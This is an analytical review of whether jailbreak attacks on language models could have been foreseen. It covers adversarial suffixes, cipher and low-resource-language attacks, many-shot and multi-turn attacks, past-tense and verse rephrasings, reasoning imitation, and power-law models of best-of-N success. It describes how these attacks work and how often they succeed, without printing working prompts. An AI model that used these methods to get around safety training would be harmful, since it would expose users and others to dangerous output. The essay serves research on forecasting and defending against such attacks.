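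| Past tense | 2024 | None known | – | – | No |
| Verse | 2025 | Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | Safety training may not cover unusual styles | Too broad to single out verse | No |
| Imitating a model's written reasoning | 2025 | None known | – | – | No |

Some of these verdicts depend on how broadly one defines a family of jailbreaks. For example, someone posted a Morse code jailbreak for GPT-4 online before Wei and colleagues published their paper, so a prediction made in July 2023 can't count as foreseeing coded jailbreaks in general. The table therefore covers only random codes that an attacker teaches the model within the prompt.

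### Why Carlini and colleagues expected better text attacks

In mid-2023, automated text attacks on safety-trained chat models mostly failed. Carlini and colleagues tried two existing search methods on three models. Each search could choose up to 30 tokens to make the model produce a particular toxic word or short phrase. When these tokens came after the user's question, the better method succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no chat or safety training, and 61% on LLaMA, which had no safety training. It succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna, which its developers had fine-tuned to avoid toxic output.

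Either Vicuna was hard to attack or the searches were too weak to find attacks that existed. To find out which, the researchers built test problems that they knew had solutions. They tried huge numbers of short strings on GPT-2 until they found some that made it produce a word it would normally produce about one time in a million. The better of the two search methods solved 11% of these problems, and the other solved 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 31% and 10%. The searches' failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

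The researchers also attacked four models that accept images as well as text. An image is much easier to search than a sentence because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure whether that helps, but it can't change a word by a similarly small amount. The image attacks succeeded every time on all four models.

These models convert an image into a series of activations and pass them to the language model much as if they were words. The image attacks therefore showed that some activations make a safety-trained language model produce harmful output. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that some text might have the same effect and that existing searches could easily have missed it. They conjectured that an improved search might find it. Zou and colleagues found such text a month later, in the form of adversarial suffixes.

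Carlini and colleagues deserve credit for the conjecture because they named a class of inputs and went against the results at the time. The conjecture would have looked wrong if much stronger searches had kept failing. But they said only that a better attack "may" work, and they gave no success rate or date, so no single failure could have refuted them. They also didn't conjecture that one suffix would work on many requests or transfer to commercial models, which was the more surprising part of what Zou and colleagues found.

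Carlini and colleagues had two reasons for their conjecture, and neither required any knowledge of how a model refuses. For a decade, researchers had been finding small changes to images that made classifiers give the wrong answer, and almost every neural network they tried was vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to be vulnerable too. This was a well-informed analogy, but it would have supported the same conjecture if safety training had worked in a completely different way.

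The confirmation also wasn't independent. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both the paper that made the conjecture and the one that confirmed it, and they may already have seen promising early results when they made it. The conjecture is still correct, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than a prediction that other researchers later confirmed.

An observation about how models behave helped Zou and colleagues build their attack. Carlini and colleagues had noticed that once a model began its reply with harmful text, it usually continued without further pushing. Zou and colleagues credit that work and a paper by Wei and colleagues with the idea of aiming a search at the start of the reply. When Zou and colleagues gave a search method from 2020 the same target, it did as well on Vicuna as their own, so the choice of target seems to have mattered a great deal.

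A method from 2020 was enough for Vicuna, yet nobody had found such suffixes earlier. Zou and colleagues suspect that researchers were working on a different problem. Most earlier text attacks tried to fool classifiers, for instance by altering a negative film review so that a program labelled it positive. Such an attack is interesting only if the altered review still reads as negative to a person, so researchers had little reason to study nonsense strings.

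### What Wei and colleagues expected of languages and codes

Wei and colleagues gave Base64 as their main example of mismatched generalization and then listed eleven other possibilities. Some changed letters, as in Morse code or ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. Others changed words, for example by using synonyms or splitting sensitive words into parts, and another was translation into other languages. They wrote that in many of these cases models could still follow the disguised instructions, but safety training failed to carry over.

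They also noted that developers had claimed safety training generalised across languages, and they saw the success of Base64 attacks as a reason for caution about how far it would generalise. This is a better forecast than the list entry because they disputed a specific claim and gave a reason. Three months later, two teams reported that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests in languages such as Zulu.

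But translation was too broad a category, since GPT-4 rarely gave unsafe answers in high-resource languages. Someone who had taken the list literally and translated requests into Italian would probably have concluded that the idea didn't work. Wei and colleagues didn't use their theory to narrow the choice of language, and they never tested translation on its own. The closest they came was an attack in which the model generated its own way of disguising the request, and GPT-4 produced Spanish with some of the letters replaced by symbols.

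They were more specific about codes, suggesting that GPT-5 might be able to reliably follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 couldn't. In their test, ROT13 requests succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-4, and another 62% of its replies were unclear. The suggestion was an instance of their wider claim that more capable models would be open to more attacks.

The 2024 attack that teaches a model a random code fits this reasoning well, because it depended on an ability that weaker models lacked. A tester who followed the reasoning would have tried harder codes on each new generation of models.

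Taken literally, though, Wei and colleagues predicted only that GPT-5 might be able to read ROT13, and a model that can read a code may still refuse harmful requests written in it. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 seems to have done this with Base64. The 2024 attack avoided such refusals by teaching the model codes it had never seen, an approach Wei and colleagues didn't mention. They deserve more credit for the ROT13 remark than for the one about translation, because they gave a reason why the attack would appear later.

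### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf and colleagues tried to prove something about every possible jailbreak at once. They treated a language model as a mixture of two writers, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

model = *α* × (bad writer) + (1 − *α*) × (good writer)

Safety training makes *α* very small, so the model nearly always writes like the good one. A prompt changes the balance because the model adapts its output to the text it has read so far. If the prompt looks like something the bad writer would produce, the model gives more weight to the bad writer when it continues. By Bayes' rule, the odds become

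new odds of bad to good = old odds × (probability that the bad writer produces the prompt) / (probability that the good writer does)

Suppose each sentence of the prompt multiplies these odds by *e*^*β* on average, where *β* measures how easy it is to tell the two writers apart. The odds then grow exponentially with the number of sentences, so a long enough prompt makes the bad writer dominate for any *α* above zero, however small.

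In the paper's final version, from June 2024, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues give an exact length. A prompt is guaranteed to exist that brings the model's behaviour within *ε* of the bad writer's, with a number of sentences equal to

(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4) / *β*

For example, let *β* be 2 and *ε* be 0.1. If *α* is one in a million, the formula gives a prompt of about 9 sentences. If further safety training makes the bad behaviour a million times rarer, reducing *α* to one in a trillion, the prompt grows to only about 16 sentences.

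The formula also implies that safety training can make a model easier to jailbreak. If training teaches the model to separate good and bad behaviour more sharply, *β* rises and the guaranteed prompt gets shorter. Wolf and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but it is consistent with their measurements, in which *β* was about five times larger for a safety-trained Llama-2 model than for the pretrained one.

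The proof assumes a bad writer that behaves badly after every possible prompt and never becomes hard to distinguish from the good one. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because if part of the model misbehaves whatever it reads, it is not very surprising that a prompt can bring that part out. A real model might instead contain bad behaviour that disappears in certain contexts. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the two writers from a real model.

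The theorem also doesn't show that a prompt has to be as long as the length it gives, only that this length is enough. Wolf and colleagues say informally that a better-aligned model requires a longer adversarial prompt, and they suggest limiting the length of interactions as a safety measure. That doesn't follow from the proof, because a much shorter prompt of another kind might work just as well. Adversarial suffixes, for example, are short and don't resemble anything a badly behaved writer would produce.

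To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2 13B chat to express the opposite of a desirable trait, such as agreeableness. They then prompted the ordinary model with text sampled from this copy. By their estimate, the ordinary model should have changed its behavior after about three sentences, and it did at roughly that point. Adding Llama-2's default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

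The experiment supports the idea that a prompt can gradually shift a model's behaviour. But it measured the opinions the model expressed, not whether the model answered harmful requests. The shift was also incomplete, because some replies still showed attempts to avoid the bad behaviour.

### From long prompts to hundreds of examples

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) announced an attack that looks very much like an application of this theory. The attacker fills a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. A badly behaved assistant would produce this kind of text, so each dialogue should make the model a little more likely to act like one. In the accompanying paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that five such dialogues had no effect on Claude 2.0 but 256 worked consistently.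 Anthropic also said that the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely would be to limit prompt length, as Wolf and colleagues had suggested a year earlier.

Only the April 2023 version of Wolf and colleagues' paper can count as foresight, because the final version appeared two months after Anthropic's announcement. The April version includes the main theorem, the link between a prompt's length and its power, and the proposal to limit length. It doesn't mention examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. A tester who read it would have known to try long prompts full of bad behaviour. This is more specific than trying anything unusual, but the tester would still have had to work out much of the attack.

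Even with the later measurements, a forecaster couldn't have used the theory to estimate whether the attack would take three examples or three hundred. In the final version, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/*α*) at 18 to 30 and *β* at 5 to 20 for the traits they studied. If log(1/*α*) were the same for Claude 2.0 and the balance tipped at around 256 examples, *β* would be only about 0.07 to 0.12 per example, at least 40 times smaller than their lowest estimate. The models and behaviours were different, so this discrepancy doesn't refute the theory.

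Someone could also have found the attack without any theory. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues tested a prompt containing a few examples of harmful requests with answers, and it succeeded on 53% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Anil and colleagues credit two other papers from 2023 with proposing and studying short versions. According to *PANDAS* (2025), these earlier attacks typically used 8 to 16 examples. During 2023, the longest prompts that models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. A curious person could then have tried the same attack with more examples, and Anthropic thought other people would probably soon discover the longer version independently.

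Anthropic nonetheless described the attack as an example of the "unforeseen consequences" of an apparently harmless improvement. Both descriptions can be true, because the idea was easy to find once long prompts existed, but developers apparently didn't anticipate it when they decided to allow them.

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) also complicates the explanation. It reports that long prompts can weaken safety training even when they consist of meaningless text or the same simple example repeated. In Wolf and colleagues' model, meaningless text shouldn't have this effect, because it should provide no evidence that the writer is badly behaved. Long prompts may therefore weaken refusal in a second way that doesn't depend on the behaviour they contain.

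*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) explains the attack as a kind of learning that happens while the model reads the prompt, and reports that a defence using a single demonstration greatly reduces the attack's success. By Wolf and colleagues' estimates, one safe sentence should cancel only two or three harmful ones if the two-writer model is the whole explanation. The large effect of one demonstration suggests that models don't simply add up the evidence in this way, though a demonstration may be longer than a sentence.

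### Multi-turn attacks

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. The early messages may be acceptable on their own, and the model's replies to them become part of its input for the later ones. Such attacks can be much more effective than a single request, as they were in Marx and Dunaiski's tests.

Wei and colleagues listed the effectiveness of "multi-round interactions" among the open questions at the end of their paper. The question deserved study, but it doesn't count as foresight because they didn't predict an answer. The idea was also already public. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, an April 2023 paper they cite, describes an attack of this kind in its title, although it tried to extract personal information and didn't cover harmful requests in general.

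Other authors in the summer of 2023 also treated attacks spread over several messages as familiar. Carlini and colleagues wrote that people had been getting harmful content out of chatbots by interacting with them repeatedly. Zou and colleagues gave an example of a successful attack on Claude 2 in which they first had it play a simple word game and then used a suffix. They thought it should be possible to automate such two-prompt attacks.

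Wolf and colleagues also had a theory of conversations, but it led to the opposite conclusion, that an attacker would need more text in a conversation than in a single prompt. When a model refuses a harmful request, the refusal becomes part of the text it reads next. A refusal looks like the work of the good writer, so it makes the good writer more likely again. In the final version of the theory, each sentence the model writes adds roughly two or three sentences to the length they can guarantee will work, so a two-sentence refusal adds about four to six.

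This explains why repeating a refused request is often a poor strategy, but not why multi-turn attacks work so well. They probably work because a skilled attacker avoids early refusals by starting with harmless messages. The model cooperates, and its cooperative replies don't push it back towards refusing. Wolf and colleagues recognised that once the model has started to misbehave, its replies can help the attacker. But they assumed that the model would resist at first, and didn't consider an attacker who begins with questions it has no reason to refuse.

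### Past tense, verse and written reasoning

The past-tense attack would have been hard to predict from the theories of 2023. Wei and colleagues focused on strange inputs, and their list contains nothing as ordinary as a change of tense, so a tester who followed their advice would have moved further from plain English.

Wei and colleagues tested an attack called "poems", which asked for several poems on harmless subjects along with a prose answer to the harmful request. It tested distraction and unusual output, and succeeded on only 12% of requests with both GPT-4 and Claude. Their paper doesn't mention writing the harmful request itself as a poem, and their wider principle gave a tester no more reason to try verse than any other style.

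Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gave attackers a new kind of text to imitate. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that text resembling a model's own reasoning could lead it to skip its usual reasoning about whether to refuse. Shida and colleagues, by contrast, attacked the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b with a combination of three older techniques.

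In hindsight, one could have derived the attack from prefix injection, because a model that tends to continue from an agreeable opening might also continue from reasoning that concludes it should help. The closest thing to a forecast in 2023 was Wei and colleagues' warning that models can acquire abilities unpredictably and that developers will find it hard to prepare for new ones. That warning was sensible, but it would fit an attack on any new ability, so it doesn't count as a prediction of this one.

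### Long lists, hindsight and private knowledge

The table favours forecasters because it starts from families that turned out to work, and so leaves out predictions that failed. Forecasters look worse if we start from their forecasts instead. Some of the eleven possibilities that Wei and colleagues listed besides Base64 were weak even at the time. With GPT-4, replacing letters with similar-looking symbols succeeded on three of 32 requests, compared with one for the plain requests. It succeeded on none with Claude. If Wei and colleagues get credit for listing translation, weak entries like this one should count against them.

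Part of the list recorded what people were already doing, and the list wasn't meant as a set of forecasts. Wei and colleagues cite the online post about Morse code, and both an academic paper and a Reddit post for splitting sensitive words. They describe jailbreaks as discovered and shared by many people in a decentralised way. Someone may well have mentioned translation earlier in a forum or chat log, in which case Wei and colleagues' remark about it would be a report of current practice and not a prediction.

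A small group of people also knew about some attacks for months before they were published. Wei and colleagues gave their preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing, and Zou and colleagues gave theirs to four developers. Anthropic told other companies and academic researchers about the attack that uses hundreds of examples before announcing it. Someone in this group might have based a forecast on private results, or made a good forecast that never became public, so the table could overstate or understate how much was foreseen.

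Much of what skilled attackers know may never be written down in a form that anyone could check. When the suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one member of Zou's team reworded those requests by hand, spending no more than 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then worked, often after a change as simple as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. That person was evidently good at guessing which wording would succeed. A fair test of theoretical forecasts would compare them with guesses by people like this, but none of the remarks in the table includes such a comparison.

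### An attack found by studying neurons

None of the forecasts in the table came from looking inside a model that refuses. There is a better example from computer vision, involving CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with written descriptions. (CLIP also processes the images for LLaVA, one of the models that Carlini and colleagues attacked.)

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) studied which images activated individual neurons in CLIP. Some neurons responded to the same concept in several forms, such as a photograph, a drawing and the written name. Putting the name of one object on a different object might therefore make the model misidentify it. The researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack.

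The CLIP result comes closer to passing the hardest test than any internal explanation of jailbreaks. The internal finding suggested a class of inputs that people could describe in a sentence and make with a pen, and those inputs worked. But the neurons may not have been necessary for the prediction, because OpenAI had already tested CLIP's ability to read text in images, and someone who knew about that ability could have guessed that a label might influence the model too much. The attack also isn't a jailbreak, because CLIP was only naming objects and had no refusals to overcome.

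Studies of refusal have not yet led to the discovery of a new kind of jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction that lets people disable refusal in open models, but by changing the model rather than its input. Ben-Tov and colleagues used an explanation of how adversarial suffixes work inside the model to strengthen them, but these suffixes were already well known.

The difference may be that CLIP's neurons corresponded to things people can recognise. Once researchers knew that a neuron responded to both an object and its name, it was obvious what to write on the label. Researchers who know that a jailbreak must weaken a refusal direction still don't know which sentences will do so. LOCA does use directions that researchers try to describe in words, and in one case it linked a jailbreak to the appearance of an ordinary programming request. A researcher could have predicted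 from this that other harmful requests resembling code would also succeed, but CodeAttack had already shown that.

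## How far can attacks be predicted without explaining them?

A tester who knows that CodeAttack works can guess that other requests disguised as programming will work too, without knowing what the disguise changes inside the model. The best argument for this kind of forecasting is that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* on 32 attack papers from November 2022 to November 2024.

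### A dictionary of old techniques

An automated pipeline compared harmful requests with their jailbreak versions and listed the techniques, or "skills", that turned one into the other. For example, several attacks with different names share the skill of presenting a request as academic research. The pipeline extracted 16,901 skills, many of which overlapped.

Dabas and colleagues compressed this collection with dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of basic elements that can rebuild everything in a larger set. If *s* is a list of numbers that represents one skill, and *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the elements, the method looks for

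*s* ≈ *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

with most of the weights *w* equal to zero. The sparse autoencoder in LOCA does something similar with activations. The result was a dictionary of about 397 elements, called primitives, and a language model wrote a readable description of each one.

To test the idea on new attacks, the researchers built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to describe the skills in later ones. Each new skill took about five to seven primitives on average, according to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. The researchers also scored how well the old primitives accounted for the new skills. The score rose as they added more attacks to the dictionary, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 (the project page doesn't include the scale). They interpret the plateau as a sign that attackers are inventing fewer new techniques.

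### Describing a combination and choosing one

Describing a later attack using existing primitives is much easier than predicting which combination will work. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397, and about 290 trillion to choose seven. One attack may use several skills, and an attacker also has to turn the chosen primitives into a prompt. Most of these combinations presumably don't work, and the dictionary doesn't rank them.

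The good fit may also be partly due to the size of the dictionary. With 397 primitives, the method could probably describe plenty of text that isn't a jailbreak, such as advice on writing persuasive letters. Scoring failed jailbreaks in the same way would be a useful check. If they also scored about 4.3, the score wouldn't indicate what makes an attack succeed.

The later attacks also came from a period of only about three months, when researchers were still building on many of the same papers. Verse, reported as a jailbreak in 2025, would be a harder test. With the dictionary, we might describe it as a mixture of creative framing and indirect wording, but that description would fit many other styles.

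A tester also cannot predict how well a combination of techniques will work by adding up how well each works alone, because the techniques may depend on one another, as the parts of Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play prompts did.

### Training on combinations

A defence can prepare a model for many combinations of primitives without predicting exactly which one an attacker will use. Dabas and colleagues' training method, ASCoT, applies varied mixtures of primitives to harmful requests and trains the model to resist the results. On Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, it substantially reduced harmful replies to attacks that weren't in the training data, including multi-turn ones, while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. A model trained this way did better than OpenAI's o4-mini against most families of attack, with a similar rate of unnecessary refusals.

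This is better evidence for the recombination idea than the descriptions are, because training on mixtures of old skills shouldn't have helped much if the later attacks had depended on something new. Dabas and colleagues report that covering more skills mattered, not just adding more data, and that deeper mixtures helped against more elaborate attacks. But any sufficiently varied set of harmful prompts might make a model harder to jailbreak. To show that the dictionary itself matters, researchers would need to compare training on prompts built from it with training on equally varied prompts written without it.

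*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now find stronger attack algorithms by searching from published methods. This suggests that known techniques can still be combined and refined in many useful ways. But the agents learn which combinations work by running them, so the result doesn't make those combinations predictable.

### More examples in the prompt

Some regularities are precise enough to write as a formula. In their work on prompts filled with invented dialogues, Anil and colleagues measured how the probability of a harmful answer changes as the attacker adds examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the pattern they found across several models and types of jailbreak, and reproduces it on Llama-3.1-8B. If *P* is the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer and *n* is the number of examples, then approximately

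−log *P* = *c* × *n*^(−*d*)

where *c* and *d* are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law, in which multiplying *n* by a given factor always divides −log *P* by the same amount.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 1/3 and −log *P* is 8 with four examples. Every eightfold increase in the number of examples then halves −log *P*. The probability of the harmful answer is 0.03% with 4 examples, 1.8% with 32, 14% with 256 and 37% with 2,048. A tester who tried only four would probably see no effect, even though the probability was already rising smoothly. This may be why the attack on Claude 2.0 failed with five dialogues but worked with 256.

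A developer can fit the curve to short prompts and use it to estimate how likely the model would be to give particular answers to prompts longer than it currently accepts. Converting that probability into a success rate requires further measurement.

The curve also differs from the one implied by the simplest version of Wolf and colleagues' theory. In their two-writer model, −log *P* should fall in roughly equal steps until the bad writer dominates, and then level off. In a power law, each example lowers −log *P* less than the one before. The fitted curve would give a better estimate of how many examples an attack needs, but researchers could fit it only once they knew about the attack.

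### More attempts at the same request

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that takes very little skill. It keeps trying versions of a request with small random changes to the text, such as different capitalisation, until one gets a harmful reply. They tested up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests and checked by hand every reply the grader flagged. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time, but the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o it reached 89%.

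The share of requests broken within *N* attempts approximately followed

−log(success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

where the logarithm is natural and *a* and *b* depend on the model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted *a* = 3.436 and *b* = 0.312. With 100 attempts, *N*^(−*b*) is 0.238, so the right-hand side is 0.817 and the success rate is *e*^(−0.817), or 44%. With 10,000 attempts the formula gives 82%. Both figures are within five percentage points of the measured rates. For 100,000 attempts, ten times more than anyone made in the experiment, *N*^(−*b*) is 0.0275, the right-hand side is 0.095 and the predicted success rate is 91%.

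The fit used data from the whole curve, so its agreement at 10,000 attempts isn't a forecast. Hughes and colleagues then made forecasts by fitting the formula to only 1,000 attempts. Their predictions for 10,000 attempts with text were off by 4.4 points on average, or 4.6 points when similar tests with images and speech are included. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best.

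Hughes and colleagues could forecast the overall success rate without knowing why any particular version worked. They found no pattern that separated successful versions from failed ones, and a successful version worked again only about 30% of the time. They also found that requests hard to break on one model tended to be hard to break on others, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models. A tester can use one model to guess which requests will be hardest to break on another.

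Schaeffer and colleagues explained why the average follows a power law. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially. The average over many requests shrinks more slowly because a few very hard ones keep failing. For example, if *p* were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average chance of failure would be 1/(*N* + 1). Ten times as many attempts would cut that chance to about a tenth, which is a power law with *b* = 1. A larger share of very hard requests makes *b* smaller, so the exponent depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model.

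This may also explain why success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack succeeded on every request within the limit, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate. Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of 94% for what appears to be the same model, probably because they had removed the grader's false positives. A few of the successes that Schaeffer and colleagues counted may therefore not have been real.

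Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the same reasoning to forecast from fewer attempts. They assumed that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After 100 attempts at each request, they estimated

success within *N* attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success within 100) × (100/*N*)^*α*

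where a smaller *α* means that more of the requests are very hard. They tested three attacks on two models with two graders. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a method that took each request's measured success rate as exact. The simpler method does badly partly because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never break.

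### Does success really follow a power law?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) challenged the power law. Most of the experiments used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent the words instead of changing letters. Adding this noise requires access to the weights. A test with changed letters on one model gave the same general pattern.

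A power law has a constant exponent. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli found that the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter grader, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. A power law fitted to the early attempts therefore predicts too many failed attacks later. This may be one reason Hughes and colleagues' forecasts of attack success were too low for the most vulnerable models.

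Earlier in 2026, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had reported that the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Biroli saw this too but traced it to the size of the test set. Once the attack has almost certainly broken all but the hardest request in a set of 400, the average failure rate is about (1 − *p*)^*N*/400, where *p* is the attack's success probability on that request. This falls exponentially, whatever pattern the attack would follow on an unlimited supply of requests.

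To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of the requests. The exponential fall began later in larger subsets, as the explanation predicts. This is good evidence that the explanation holds for Biroli's own data, but Biroli says only that Halder and colleagues' result is consistent with the same cause.

Grading errors also affect the end of the curve. Biroli took the replies to the 20 hardest requests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and hand-labelled those that the main grader had flagged as harmful but the stricter one hadn't. Only 2 of these 97 replies were harmful. Many of the hardest requests therefore seemed to get harmful replies because the main grader had made mistakes.

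### A better curve or an explanation?

Biroli's replacement for the power law borrows from the physics of glass, in which heat lets particles jump over energy barriers. The chance that one reply is harmful is

*p* = *e*^(−*α* − *η*/*T*)

where *α* is a fixed barrier for the request (not the exponent in Feng and colleagues' formula), *η* is a further barrier that varies with the random change, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. If the formula would give more than 1, the chance is simply 1. Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of the fixed barriers, the average and spread of the requests' susceptibility to random changes, and the correlation between the two.

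Biroli fitted these numbers to 100 attempts, then predicted the share of requests for which every attempt would fail, for up to 10,000 attempts. On two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' beta distribution.

This accuracy is weak evidence for the barriers. When the attacker takes only one reply per random change, the forecast depends only on how success probabilities vary between requests. Biroli in effect replaced the beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard requests, and a statistician could have chosen the same distribution without using physics.

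Biroli's temperature results are harder to dismiss as curve fitting. In the formula, temperature affects *η* but not *α*. Using data from one temperature, Biroli predicted success at four others. The errors were about four to seven times smaller than those of a version in which temperature affected both barriers.

Biroli also looked for the second barrier inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A probe on the activation at the end of the prompt predicted fairly well which random changes would work best on a given request. Biroli then adjusted the noise to shift the probe's reading by roughly its normal variation. The rate of harmful replies rose from 5.6% to 16.4% when the shift lowered the supposed barrier, and fell to 2.2% when the shift raised it. Adjusting the noise in a random direction left the rate near 6%.

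That is causal evidence that the probe found something that matters. But directly changing the activation by the same amount had only about a thirtieth of the effect the correlation suggested, so the noise changes the reply mainly through something other than the direction the probe reads. On Gemma-2-9B, a similar probe explained only 19% of the variation, though much of the rest was measurement noise.

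The model mostly provides a better fit, with some evidence for an internal mechanism. It doesn't derive the height of a barrier from a language model's training or from the words of a request, and Biroli had to refit the five numbers for different language models, kinds of noise and graders. It also covers only independent attempts, which excludes attacks that are adjusted after each failure, such as a suffix search or repeated rewording.

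### Predicting which models are vulnerable

The formulas for repeated attempts need attack results from the model in question. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to reduce the amount of testing by comparing a new model with others whose results they already had. They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two models is

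distance = √(average squared distance between their replies to each prompt)

Models that give similar replies tend to have similar attack success rates, so one can estimate a new model's susceptibility from the rates of the models most similar to it. Angell and colleagues similarly found that jailbreaks transfer more reliably between models that represent prompts in similar ways, but Helm and colleagues needed only the text of the replies.

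They tested the method on 79 of the models, repeatedly using 50 to make predictions about the other 29. A full evaluation took 2,622 prompts. Using only 50 prompts, they identified the most susceptible quarter of models with a precision-recall score of 0.94. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.25.

Most of that accuracy came from attacking the new model directly. With 50 prompts, the new model's own results received 84% of the weight in the combined estimate, and the estimate from similar models received 16%. With one prompt, the new model's own result received only 17%. The estimate from similar models is therefore most useful when a developer can run only a few tests.

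Harmless prompts were about as useful for comparing models as prompts from a typical harmful category. How a model generally replies seems to help predict its susceptibility to attacks, so developers might be able to do some screening without sending dangerous requests. The method doesn't show which habits matter or whether changing them would make a model safer.

The 0.94 figure also comes from replies graded by phrase matching. A language model grader ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates. All the attack prompts came from one existing collection, and a model that resists those might still be vulnerable to a new family of attacks.

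### Where the forecasts break down

These methods predict success rates well when the attack, model, requests and grader stay the same and only the number of attempts or examples changes. They can also predict a change in the ranking of two attacks. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random text changes worked less often than machine-generated suffixes on a single attempt but overtook them by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%. The forecasts from 100 attempts were 89% and 74%.

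The effect of combining attacks is harder to forecast, and in one case it could not have been predicted from the separate results for the two attacks. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt with 100 examples of compliance succeeded by itself on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they added random changes to the prompt, they needed 274 attempts to reach a 74% success rate, compared with about 6,000 using random changes alone.

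A combined attack can also change the shape of the curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied a version of Feng and colleagues' method to one such attack and found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100 attempts. Even after the researchers allowed for requests that could never succeed, a single beta distribution didn't fit the rest. A forecast that assumes such a distribution could therefore be wrong even with plenty of data.

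Changing the grader can affect the measured success rate more than changing the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain harmful requests, phrase matching gave a success rate of 100%, a stricter grader gave half that, and an informal reading by hand gave 42%. They leave open how many of the extra successes from repeated attempts are real rather than incoherent replies that the grader wrongly counted. Grading errors accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do, so a smooth curve doesn't show how many of the successes are real.

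All of these formulas start from measurements of an attack that someone has already tried. In early 2025, a developer could have used Hughes and colleagues' curve to estimate how many random variations it would take to jailbreak GPT-4o on most requests, but would have had no reason, based on the curve, to try writing those requests as poems.
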